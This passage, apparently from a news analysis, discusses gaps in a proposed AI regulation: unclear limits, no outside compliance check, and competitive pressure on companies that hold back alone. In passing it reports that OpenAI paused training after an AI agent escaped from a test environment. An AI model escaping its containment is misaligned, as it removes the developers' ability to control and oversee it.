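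Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen if one did not. Without an outside check, regulators would depend on each company's own account of its safeguards, as they did with Boeing and Cruise. A company that holds back alone also loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and described the competitive disadvantage as real. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, but VandeHei and Allen reported on December 2 that the US had passed no such law since the September essay.
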